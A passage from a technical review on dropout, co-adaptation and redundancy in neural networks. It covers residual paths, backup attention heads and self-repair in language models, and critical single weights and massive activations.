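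Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 networks separately on MNIST, each with one random mask that stayed fixed throughout training and testing. Averaging the predictions of all 360 gave an error of 1.66 per cent. One network trained with the same settings and ordinary dropout had an error of 1.06 per cent.

The separate networks had some handicaps. Warde-Farley and colleagues used training settings chosen for dropout, and said it was unclear how to tune so many separate networks for a fairer comparison. They also trained each one on a random resampling of the data, which leaves out about 37 per cent of the images on average. The 360 separate networks were also far fewer than the thinned networks that dropout can sample, although most of the benefit of averaging usually comes from the first ten.

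Even so, the result suggests that sharing weights is useful in itself. A weight that belongs to many thinned networks has to work in all of them, so it can't depend on the peculiarities of one. Hinton and colleagues had argued that this sharing regularizes the weights much better than pulling them towards zero. *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning* (2017), a theoretical study, similarly found that using a different set of hidden units at every step did better than dividing the network into fixed sub-networks and training each independently. But it also found that dropout performed no better than a penalty on the squared weights, which agrees with the formula for linear regression.

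Warde-Farley and colleagues left open how much of dropout's benefit comes from averaging a huge ensemble and how much from units learning to work in many combinations. In their other experiment, the same random masks brought almost no benefit when training rewarded only the ensemble's combined answer, which fits the second explanation.

Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, studied sub-networks that depend on the image being classified, whereas dropout selects them at random. (The lead author is Rupesh Srivastava, not Nitish Srivastava, who led the 2014 dropout paper.) Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative, so each image activates only some of the units, and these form a sub-network. The researchers recorded which units in the last hidden layer were active for each MNIST image,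 ignoring how strongly they responded. They then classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar sets of active units. In a network trained without dropout, this method made 158 errors on the test images, compared with 161 for the network's own output, so the set of active units alone carried nearly all the information needed to classify the images.

To test how dropout affects these sub-networks, the researchers trained networks with three hidden layers of 800 units from five different starting points, once without dropout and once with it. They first stopped training the dropout networks when their accuracy on held-out images matched that of the networks without dropout. At that point, the active sets were about equally informative in both. Those in the dropout networks became more informative only as training continued and the overall error fell further.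 The paper takes this as support for the view that dropout prevents co-adaptation, but the support is weak because the sub-networks were no better than the whole network's accuracy would suggest. Any method that reduced the error as much might have improved them equally.

### Removing more units than dropout did

Training with missing units should at least teach a network to work without them. In the networks that Morcos and colleagues trained to memorise shuffled labels, dropout made them robust to missing units only up to the fraction it had removed during training.

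The protection from redundant copies can end abruptly as more units go missing. Suppose a network has three copies of every detector and needs at least one working copy of each of ten detectors to recognise an image. If 10 per cent of the units are missing at random, all three copies of a given detector are missing one time in a thousand, and the network recognises 99 per cent of the images. If half the units are missing, all three copies are missing one time in eight, and the network recognises only 26 per cent.

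Networks trained on the correct labels lost accuracy much more slowly when a larger fraction of their units was removed than dropout had removed in training. Those trained with 10, 20 and 30 per cent dropout tolerated losses about equally well. If dropout had been the main source of this tolerance, the networks trained with 30 per cent should have coped with more losses than those trained with 10. Their tolerance more likely came from finding real patterns in the digits, as Morcos and colleagues argued about networks in general.

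Batch normalization, another training method, improved tolerance to the loss of units more than dropout did, without removing any units during training. It rescales each unit's activity using the average and spread of that activity over the current batch of examples. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with batch normalization withstood the removal of units consistently and substantially better than those trained without it. Units in the batch-normalized networks also responded less exclusively to a single class of image, so information about each class was less concentrated in a few units.

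### Can dropout cause co-adaptation?

Helmbold and Long pose the most direct challenge to the standard explanation. They studied a task in which the inputs are either all 0 or all 1. They proved that, with more than 18 inputs and wide enough hidden layers, every setting of the weights that minimises the expected error under dropout includes negative weights. The same is true with two inputs. Fitting the data does not require these negative weights, which serve only to cancel the fluctuations from dropped inputs.

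Helmbold and Long also checked whether ordinary training has this tendency. They trained 1,000 pairs of small networks with five inputs. Both networks in a pair began with identical weights, but only one used dropout. The dropout network ended up with more negative weights than its partner in 584 pairs, fewer in 338 and the same number in 78. They concluded that the relationship between dropout and co-adaptation is not simple.

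The blocks of units in their solution suggest a reply. With K inputs, each block has K units, so a layer of n units contains n/K blocks. When all the inputs are 1, a network with one hidden layer has a relative error of

1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴷ)/(1 + K/n)

under dropout. If there are B blocks and K is large, this is very nearly 1/(B + 1), which is the formula for B identical units. Each block therefore acts as one copy. The units within a block are closely coordinated, but the blocks can replace one another. This is co-adaptation in small groups with redundancy among the groups, much like the ten conspiracies.

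With 64 inputs, this arrangement also needs about 4,000 hidden units before it does better under dropout than a network that simply adds up its inputs. Helmbold and Long also assumed that dropout removes half the inputs, while common practice is to remove a fifth. But removing half the units of a hidden layer is normal, and the next layer could compensate for that in the same way. They warned that dropout may work less well when a layer with few active units feeds a wider one, because the wider layer may use some of its capacity to cancel the noise.

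Negative weights are only an indirect sign of co-adaptation. A unit can also have them because it has learned that a feature is evidence against an answer. The direct measurements in shallow networks mentioned at the beginning showed less co-adaptation with stronger dropout.

In *Continuous Dropout*, Shen, Tian and colleagues (2019) proposed an alternative to ordinary dropout that multiplies each unit's output by a random number from a continuous range. They objected that ordinary dropout does little against co-adaptation among units in the same layer, because its penalty contains the squares of individual contributions and no terms that link one unit to another. This objection is too strong for at least one kind of co-adaptation, since the squares alone were enough to penalize the cancelling pair heavily and shrink the correcting unit's weight almost to nothing. But it has some merit for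 units that make the same mistakes, because the penalty is the same whether or not their mistakes match.

### Where the conspiracy comparison fails

Thinned networks have many units in common, whereas the ten conspiracies have no members in common. With p = 0.5, two thinned networks drawn at random share on average half of their hidden units and a quarter of their weights between hidden layers. In a network with 1,600 hidden units, the probability that they share none is about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Each thinned network is also large, with about 800 of the 1,600 units, while each small conspiracy has only five of the fifty people.

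Thinned networks also share weights, so they do not learn separately. A weight between two hidden layers belongs to a quarter of all the thinned networks, and changing it while training one of them changes it in the rest. They share errors too. If a unit responds to a thick pen stroke as if it were the bar of a 7, half of the thinned networks contain that error. The formula for the variance of an average implies that averaging can do little to reduce errors that so many networks share.

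The comparison works better for smaller groups of units within the network. All the units in a group of five are present in one training case in 32, or about 5.6 million of the 180 million cases in the 2012 experiments. All the units in a group of fifty are present in about one case in 10¹⁵, so this would almost certainly never happen in those experiments. A solution that needs five particular units therefore has many chances to prove useful in training, while one that needs fifty has practically none. The probability calculation for conspirators applies here because dropout removes units independently.

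Yet the improvement in prediction does not seem to require removing units. *Dropout* also tested a version that multiplies each unit's output by a random number from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p. This noise has the same mean and variance as ordinary dropout with rescaling, and it leads to the same penalty in linear regression. The error on MNIST was 0.95 per cent, compared with 1.08 for ordinary dropout, and on CIFAR-10 it was 12.5 per cent, compared with 12.6. All the units are present in this version, but each is unreliable. Prediction apparently improves because units can't depend on one another.

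### Dropout in language models

Large language models are now mostly trained without dropout in pretraining, their main training phase. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) traced the decline from a usual rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Reports on more recent open models, such as LLaMA, mention no dropout. These newer models are often trained on each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit.

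Liu and colleagues tested whether language models do better without dropout. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two versions of Pythia, which predicts the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The models trained without dropout were better at predicting held-out text, choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair and answering questions about a passage, and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Higher dropout rates did more harm. Using dropout only for the first 35 per cent of training, which other researchers had suggested to help models fit their data, also gave worse results than not using it.

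One possible reason follows from the formula for identical units. The best total weight under dropout is n/(n + 1) instead of 1, which makes the intact network somewhat less accurate but better able to tolerate missing units. When data are scarce, dropout can reduce overfitting enough to outweigh this loss of accuracy. But there is little overfitting to reduce when every example is new, and the intact network is still less accurate.

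In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues found a hint that dropout makes language models store facts redundantly. When they used MEND, a method that changes the weights, to edit individual facts in the trained BERT models, they succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, provided that these had trained for long enough. They suggested that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so that changing one is not enough. However, they did not look for these copies, and dropout made no notable difference with ReFT, which changes the model's internal signals instead. If they are right, the redundancy protects facts against deliberate changes as well as accidental losses, which makes a model harder to correct.

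The case against dropout applies only to models that see their data once. Liu and colleagues kept dropout on when they later trained the models on question answering, because that involved several passes through the examples. Repeated passes are becoming more common in pretraining too, as computing power grows faster than the supply of text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated text adds almost nothing after a few passes, and that many more passes make predictions on new text worse.

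Recent remedies often randomly alter the text instead of the units. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) proposes dropping tokens during repeated training on limited data. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token from text with some tokens randomly masked. They estimated that this helped about as much as increasing the amount of distinct text by a factor of 1.3. Like the dropped pixels in the 2012 experiments, masked tokens train a model to use whatever evidence is left. A model can learn this without spare units, so these methods may improve prediction without making the network more robust to losing its own parts.

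## Redundancy that arises without dropout: residual paths, repeated units and backup components

A network can tolerate missing parts even if none were removed during training. In many deep networks, this is partly because signals can bypass a layer as well as go through it. Wide layers can also contain several groups of units that carry the same information, and some components of language models contribute more when others stop working.

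### Residual connections as many paths

A residual connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output. Designers usually group two or three layers into a block and give each block one such connection. If y₀ is the input to the first block and f₁ is the function that the block computes, the block passes on

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀).

The second block passes on y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁), and so on. Each block therefore computes a change to its input. In an ordinary layered network, the first layer passes only f₁(y₀) to the next layer.

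Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, described such a network as a collection of paths. At every block, a signal can go through the block or skip it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. Substituting each equation into the next gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

The eight paths are easier to see if each block only multiplies its input by a number. With multipliers a₁, a₂ and a₃, the output is (1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)(1 + a₃)y₀, which expands to

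y₃ = (1 + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃ + a₁a₂a₃)y₀.

The 1 is the path that skips every block, and a₁a₃ is the path through the first and third blocks. Without residual connections, the only term would be a₁a₂a₃, and losing any block would reduce the output to zero. With residual connections, losing the second block removes the four terms that contain a₂ and leaves the other four.

Real blocks are nonlinear, so the third block's response to the sum of several signals usually differs from the sum of its responses to each. The eight paths describe the wiring accurately, but the output does not split neatly into contributions from eight small networks.

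### Deleting blocks from a trained network

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network, arranged in 54 blocks, on CIFAR-10. They then deleted one block at a time, leaving its residual connection in place, and tested the network without retraining it. For comparison, they did the same with single layers of a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, and its accuracy fell to chance (10 per cent with ten classes) whichever layer they deleted. Deleting a block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the damage was modest. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

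Removing one layer from the VGG network is a bigger change than removing one block from the residual network, because the layer is a fifteenth of its network and the block is a fifty-fourth. But the residual network also tolerated much larger removals. With 10 blocks missing, its error was around 20 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent when intact and 90 per cent for the VGG network without one layer. With 20 blocks missing, its performance dropped severely.

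The network had not been trained with blocks missing. Veit and colleagues also tested a network trained with stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that leaves out random blocks during training. It tolerated deletions only slightly better than the network trained without it.

Deleting 10 blocks reduces the number of paths from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁴⁴. The surviving share is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, although the paper prints a factor of roughly 10⁻⁶. Veit and colleagues explained the network's tolerance by the fact that deletions mostly remove long paths. A path through x blocks survives only if none of the d deleted blocks lies on it, so the surviving share of paths of that length in a network of n blocks is

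C(n − d, x)/C(n, x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With 10 of 54 blocks missing, 34 per cent of the paths through 5 blocks survive and 10 per cent of those through 10 blocks, but only 0.04 per cent of those through 27 blocks, which is the average length.

Short paths also matter more than long ones in training. Veit and colleagues measured how much of the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes each weight, reached the input along paths of different lengths. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Almost all of it came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. They then trained a new network using 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so that the average path went through 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96 per cent, not significantly different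 from the 6.10 per cent of the network trained in the usual way.

### An ensemble or a running estimate?

Veit and colleagues concluded that residual networks behave like ensembles of relatively shallow networks, though they are "not strict ensembles". Their main evidence was that the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, as it does when an ensemble loses members. The error also rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs of blocks, which creates paths that were not used in training.

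However, the paths are much less independent than the members of an ensemble. Like dropout's thinned networks, they learn together and share errors, since each block lies on half of all the paths. The network also tolerated far less damage than its number of paths would lead one to expect. An ensemble gets most of its benefit from its first ten members, and the damaged network still had about 18 trillion (2⁴⁴) paths. If these were anything like independent members, losing the rest should have made almost no difference, but the error more than tripled. After 20 deletions, 17 billion paths remained, but the network performed badly.

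On a rival account, each block makes only a small correction to a running estimate of the answer, so losing one does little harm. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls a version of this the iterative inference hypothesis and traces the idea to Greff et al. (2017) and Jastrzębski et al. (2018). Suppose that three blocks each add 0.1 times their input to that input. The intact network turns an input of 1 into 1.1³ = 1.331, and removing one block reduces this to 1.21. The removal eliminates half the paths but lowers the output by only 9 per cent.

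Small corrections would also explain why short paths carry most of the gradient. If each of 54 blocks passes back a quarter as much gradient as its residual connection does, paths through k blocks contribute in proportion to C(54, k) × 0.25ᵏ. The average path length, weighted by contribution, is then 10.8 blocks, and about 97 per cent of the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. This is very close to what Veit and colleagues measured, so their result is not evidence for the ensemble account over the rival one.

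Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, offered further evidence for the ensemble account by replacing depth with width. Each of their blocks adds the outputs of several parallel functions. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42 per cent, while two versions of a 110-layer residual network with about as many parameters had errors of 6.37 and 6.61 per cent, so great depth was evidently not necessary. But an 8-layer network with 23 functions per block had an error of 7.37 per cent, even though its 69 functions give 2⁶⁹ paths, about 33,000 times as many as the 110-layer network has. The extra paths did not make up for having only three blocks in a row, which suggests that the order of the steps matters too.

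Other tests could separate the two accounts more clearly. If the paths form an ensemble, a small group of short paths should give a reasonable answer alone, and different groups should make partly different mistakes. If each block corrects a running estimate, a later block should be of little use without the earlier ones, and answers read out after successive blocks should gradually improve. Another test is to change one block's output. The other members of an ensemble would still make the same predictions, whereas later blocks that correct an estimate should respond to the change.

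Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, ran a version of this last test on language models, which also use residual connections. They scaled one layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size and measured the next layer's response. In many pairs of neighbouring layers, the second partly cancelled the first even in the intact model, and the cancellation changed almost in proportion to the size of the first layer's contribution. When they removed that contribution, the next layer's output sometimes shifted in the direction of what was missing, especially early in the network. These results are strong evidence that the layers are not independent members of an ensemble, but weaker evidence for a running estimate, because a layer can respond to a change without improving the estimate. Patrawala and colleagues also noted that extreme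 changes put a model in states that never occur in normal use.

The cancellation is also relevant to the conspiracy argument. Patrawala and colleagues found it in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. They compared the directions of the layers' contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. The average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so if their contributions are equally large, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first layer's contribution. The next layer removed the contribution entirely in some directions and reinforced it in others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this directly. This would be a form of co-adaptation between neighbouring layers, similar to the unit that subtracted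 the thickness of the pen stroke.

Only the GPT-2 and Phi families lacked the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link this to dropout, which is part of the design of both GPT-2 and Phi-3. The link is plausible because dropout penalizes contributions that cancel. But two families are little evidence, and they may differ from the rest in many other ways.

### Groups of units that can replace one another

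In an ordinary wide network, a random part of a layer can sometimes replace the whole layer. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random group of units in the last hidden layer of a trained network and silenced the others, without retraining the network. They repeated this with 500 random groups of each size.

One of their networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even and had 512 units in its last hidden layer. About 50 of these units, chosen at random, were enough to classify practically all the training images correctly. For CIFAR-10, about 100 of 512 units were enough, and for CIFAR-100, about 200 of 1,024. The digit network's layer therefore had room for about ten groups that could each do the task alone, and the two CIFAR layers had room for about five each.

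Doimo and colleagues call these groups clones. The groups as wholes carry the same information, although their individual units are not necessarily copies of one another. Weighted sums of the activities in a single group could reconstruct the activity of nearly every unit in the layer. The small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between units, so two groups differed only by what looked like independent noise.

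Larger groups classified new images more accurately. Doimo and colleagues compared each group's test error with that of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks. Once the groups were large enough to classify the training images, the gap between the two errors shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of units in the group. Quadrupling the number of units therefore halved the gap, just as quadrupling the number of independent measurements halves the typical error of their average. Adding units did not remove the ensemble's own error.

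Forming the groups added little to this accuracy. In a network for CIFAR-10, the whole last layer classified every training image correctly after about 160 passes through the data, and groups of 128 and 256 units reached the same point during the next 20. Over those 20 passes, the network became much better protected against losing units in that layer, but its test error fell only slightly. Nearly all the improvement in test error had come earlier.

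The groups appeared only when training included weight decay and continued until the network made no errors on the training images, and only when the earlier layers were wide enough. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not improve its test error. Weight decay may encourage redundancy for much the same reason as dropout, because its penalty is also smaller when the computation is spread across many units.

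On ImageNet, Doimo and colleagues found no such groups, even in a network with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer. The network still misclassified about 8 per cent of the training images, and half of the layer's units could not reproduce everything the whole layer represented. The network apparently had no spare capacity for repetition. Havasi and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to fit two independent sub-networks into a standard network for the same task.

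Whether units are redundant also depends on the task. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Vedant Nanda and colleagues, who kept random subsets of units from the intermediate layers of pretrained networks and found that accuracy on later tasks hardly fell. If a later task requires less information than the original one, many units can be redundant for it even though the original task required them all.

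All the groups in Doimo and colleagues' experiment also receive their input from the same earlier layers. They protect the network against losing units in the last hidden layer, but damage to the earlier layers would affect every group.

### Backup heads in language models

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers use several parts called heads, which work in parallel, to bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. MLP layers are ordinary layers of units that process each position separately. Residual connections add every layer's output to a running sum, and the model converts the final sum into a score for each possible next token. The highest-scoring token is the most probable continuation.

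In 2022, Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that can take over from others. They gave the model sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Anna". Certain heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these heads, others that had contributed little began copying the name.

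*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how one of these backup heads changed when the main name movers were removed. In the intact model, the head raised the right name's score relative to the wrong name's by only 0.07. After the removal, this rose to 0.21, while the contribution of a randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero. The backup head already gave the right name an attention weight of 0.29 out of 1 in the intact model, so most of the mechanism for taking over was in place before the removal.

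Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backups, since GPT-2 was trained with it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as requests to name an athlete's sport, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output for other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, as when layer 20 partly made up for the ablation of layer 18. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Backup can therefore arise without dropout, although dropout may still have encouraged it in GPT-2.

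Researchers measure the repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to a token's score through the running sum. The total effect is how much the score changes when the component is ablated and all later components can respond. If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues found the strongest response at the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 per cent of the score lost when a layer was removed. The repair was incomplete at every layer from the fourteenth onwards. Removing the earliest layers had a large total effect even though they added almost nothing directly to the score, so later layers evidently depended on their output.

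Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on selected facts. In several models, they replaced each head's output with its output for unrelated text. The models compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but this repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original loss, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the size of the direct effect barely predicted how far the score would fall.

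It is unclear why a model would learn to repair losses it never experiences. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself may occasionally break components, much as dropout does, and so reward backups. Rushing and Nanda suggested that repair may be a by-product of the running estimate. If a head that copies a name is missing, the signal that the name is still needed remains in the running sum, and a later head can respond to it.

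Two of Rushing and Nanda's experiments fit this suggestion. When they fed the name movers' input to the backup heads, the backups also copied names. When they added a head's own output back into its input, some heads reduced their contribution, as if the task were already complete. They also noted evidence against the idea, including some heads with basic tasks whose loss did not seem to be repaired. Where the idea applies, the backups act only if the task has not been done, unlike the ten conspiracies, which all go ahead.

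### Repair that needs no backup

A score can recover without any component taking over the lost job. McGrath and colleagues found that some late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token, an effect they called erasure. If an attention layer that raised this score is missing, the MLP layers lower it less, so the score falls by less than the missing layer's direct effect. The 70 per cent repair includes both this reduced erasure and the contributions of other attention layers. The proportions change with depth, and by layer 23 of the model's 32, almost all of the response came from reduced erasure.

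Normalization can also make up for part of the loss. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running sum by a number S that is proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′, and everything that is left counts for more. If a head's direct effect falls to zero and the later layers do not respond, the score changes by

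(S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × direct effect.

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the score by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda examined one head by replacing its output with its output for other text, and S/S′ was above 1 for about 91 per cent of the tokens where the head mattered most. When they set the head's output to zero instead, the ratio was above 1 for all of these tokens. How researchers remove a part can therefore affect how much repair they see.

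In practice, the cases differ in whether the model still gives the right answer. In the table, a component adds 1 to the right token's score, other components add 9, and a rival token scores 9.2. The component and its backup or eraser affect only the right token. Removing the component lowers the right token's score by 0.3 in every case, so the measured repair is 0.7.

| What reduces the loss | Score of the right token before and after | Score of the rival before and after | Right token still ahead? |
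|---|---|---|---|
| A backup adds 0.7 | 10 → 9.7 | 9.2 → 9.2 | Yes |
| Another component stops subtracting 0.7 | 9.3 → 9.0 | 9.2 → 9.2 | No |
| Normalization multiplies all scores by 1.078 | 10 → 9.7 | 9.2 → 9.9 | No |

Only the backup preserves the answer. With erasure, the component and its eraser together contributed 0.3, and the model loses all of it. Normalization raises the scores of both the right token and its rival, so it does not restore the right token's lead. A measured repair of 70 per cent therefore does not mean that the model recovers 70 per cent of the lost ability.

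Nobody has a reliable general figure for the share of repair that comes from true backup. Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30 per cent to normalization, but they treat this as a rough indication and describe it once as a share of the repair and once as a share of the head's direct effect. They also found that a few units in the MLP layers often account for much of the reduced erasure. In the language model Llama-7B, for example, one of the 11,008 units in the final MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. In another model, the units responsible varied from text to text, and no unit was among the top ten for more than 16 per cent of the tokens.

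More recent work disagrees about how important backup is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair comes from components that already oppose one another in the intact model, and that this opposition weakens when one side is missing. On the task with two names, it identified seven heads whose responses followed its rule for how an intervention's size affects the response. All seven worked against the right answer, so none was a backup. The head whose contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 could still be a backup, because it helps the right answer and does so more after the ablation.

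*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both mechanisms in a model with 410 million parameters by removing, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that suppress copied words did so less. By the tenth removal, the suppression had almost stopped, so reducing it further could provide little more repair. In three model families, the repair did not match the removed heads' contribution.

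### Removing several parts together

We can test for backup directly by removing parts together as well as separately. Suppose three parts can each do a job alone. Removing any one does no harm, but removing all three destroys the ability, so the joint damage is greater than the sum of the separate damages. If the three parts instead form a chain in which each is necessary, removing any one does as much damage as removing all three, so the separate damages add up to three times the joint damage.

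Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, made such a comparison in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. He used a second network to break Geneformer's internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, many of which correspond to known biological processes. For each of eight sets of three related features, he removed the features singly, in pairs and all together, using 200 cells each time. He measured the damage by how strongly the removals changed other features in a late layer.

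Removing three features from the same biological process together had, on average, 59 per cent of the sum of their individual effects. An earlier study by Kendiukhov had found 74 per cent for pairs. Across all eight sets, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 4,703 of 5,000 measurements and larger in 7. Once two features were gone, removing the third usually made little further difference. Kendiukhov concluded that redundancy is a basic property of the network and that each feature carries a copy of much the same information.

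The results show that the effects of the features overlap, but not that one feature can replace another. If the features were backups for each other, removing them together should do more damage than the sum of removing each alone, and Kendiukhov found almost no such cases. Each set contained one feature from the first layer, one from the middle and one from a later layer, so an early feature may have acted through the later ones. In that case, the joint effect would also be smaller than the sum. His measure can also fall below 100 per cent when the effects don't overlap, because it adds up their sizes and ignores their directions. If one feature raises the activity of another by 1 and a second lowers it by 1, the separate effects count as 2 and the joint effect as 0.

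The study also did not test whether Geneformer still performed its task after the removals. A useful test of the conspiracy argument would remove related features from the same layer, where none can act through another, and measure how accurate the predictions remain. If those features were backups for one another, accuracy would stay high until the last one was removed.

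## Failures that redundancy does not prevent: critical parts and shared errors

Redundant sub-networks protect a network only if no single part belongs to all of them and no single cause makes them all fail. Researchers have found that large language models often meet neither condition. Some of these models keep working without a whole layer but stop producing sensible text when they lose one particular weight.

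### A single weight

Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, depends on a single weight, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call a super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. When they set it to zero, the model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, not far above guessing, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Perplexity is a measure of uncertainty derived from the loss, and a value of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. When they kept the super weight and set the 7,000 largest other weights to zero, accuracy fell only to 69.2 per cent and perplexity rose only to 6.08, even though some of those weights were larger than the super weight.

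Random damage would almost never reveal such a weight. An experimenter who set 7,000 randomly chosen weights to zero would hit the super weight about once in a million tries.

The super weight matters because of where it is. The last step of an MLP layer combines its units' outputs into the numbers that the layer adds to the running sum. In one of Llama-7B's first layers, a single unit is extremely active, and the super weight carries its output to one position in the sum. The result is far larger than anything else there, and the residual connections carry it through the rest of the network at the same size. Removing the super weight makes the model give much more probability to punctuation and common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent, but without the super weight its most probable word was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

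Yu and colleagues also removed the weight but put back the large number it normally produces. Average accuracy rose to about 50 per cent, which recovered roughly two-fifths of the loss. The true recovery may be smaller, because two of the seven reported scores match the intact model's to the hundredth of a point, which looks like a copying error. On the other five tests, the model recovered about 31 per cent of the loss.

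### A constant that every later layer needs

These very large numbers in the running sum are called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports at most four of them among about 40,000 numbers in Llama 2 7B's running sum for a short text. The largest was around 10,000 times the typical size. They always appeared in the same two positions of the running sum, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

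The values of these four activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues set all four to zero, perplexity became too large to compute and average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. When they instead set each to its average value, accuracy was 68.94 per cent and perplexity did not change, because the model needs a constant from them. In the image networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, by contrast, fixing units at their average did more harm than fixing them at zero.

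The later layers depend on this constant. They direct most of their attention to the tokens that have massive activations, which adds nearly the same amount to the output at every position. The model also normalizes the running sum before each layer, which probably makes the loss worse. Massive activations account for nearly all of the sum's size at their tokens, so setting them to zero greatly magnifies everything else there, and the later layers receive signals unlike any in training.

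A stored constant could fully replace a massive activation, but restoring the activation after removing the super weight only partly worked. This is probably because the weight affects the same position in the running sum at every token, while restoring the activation repairs only one of the weight's effects.

### Why losing a layer can do less harm than losing a number

Removing a layer leaves its residual connection in place, so the running sum still carries what earlier layers added to the next layer. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so removing a layer in between loses that layer's contribution but keeps the massive activations. Removing the super weight damages the sum that every later layer receives, because the residual connections that let signals bypass a lost layer also make all the later paths depend on that one weight.

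The network should therefore tolerate losing most layers but not the one that creates the massive activations. A study cited in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) is consistent with this. Performance stayed stable as more layers were removed, until the removals reached the early and middle layers. Performance then collapsed, and further training did not restore it.

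The massive activations can depend on one earlier number. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that the value at a single position in the input to one MLP layer controls whether they appear. This value has to be large enough in some models and small enough in others. That number, the weights that amplify it and the massive activation form a chain in which each step is necessary.

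Concentrating so much of the signal in a few numbers also makes a network vulnerable to faults other than loss. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Google's Gemma-3 can exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and the computer then replaces them with infinity. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) measured how strongly an experimenter can drive one unit before a model's text becomes repetitive. Five Qwen and Llama models failed at 1.37 to 1.65 times a limit calculated from their weights and one run of the model, but Gemma-3 failed at 0.31 times its limit. Across eight models, those with a more concentrated running sum tended to fail sooner (a rank correlation of 0.67), although eight models are too few to establish a general rule.

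### Critical parts in other models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models. Setting two weights of OLMo-1B to zero raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000, and removing one from Mistral-7B made its perplexity too large to compute. Five other models were unaffected, so they concluded that the effect is not universal. But in those five they removed only the largest weights, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that removing the largest weights can be harmless.

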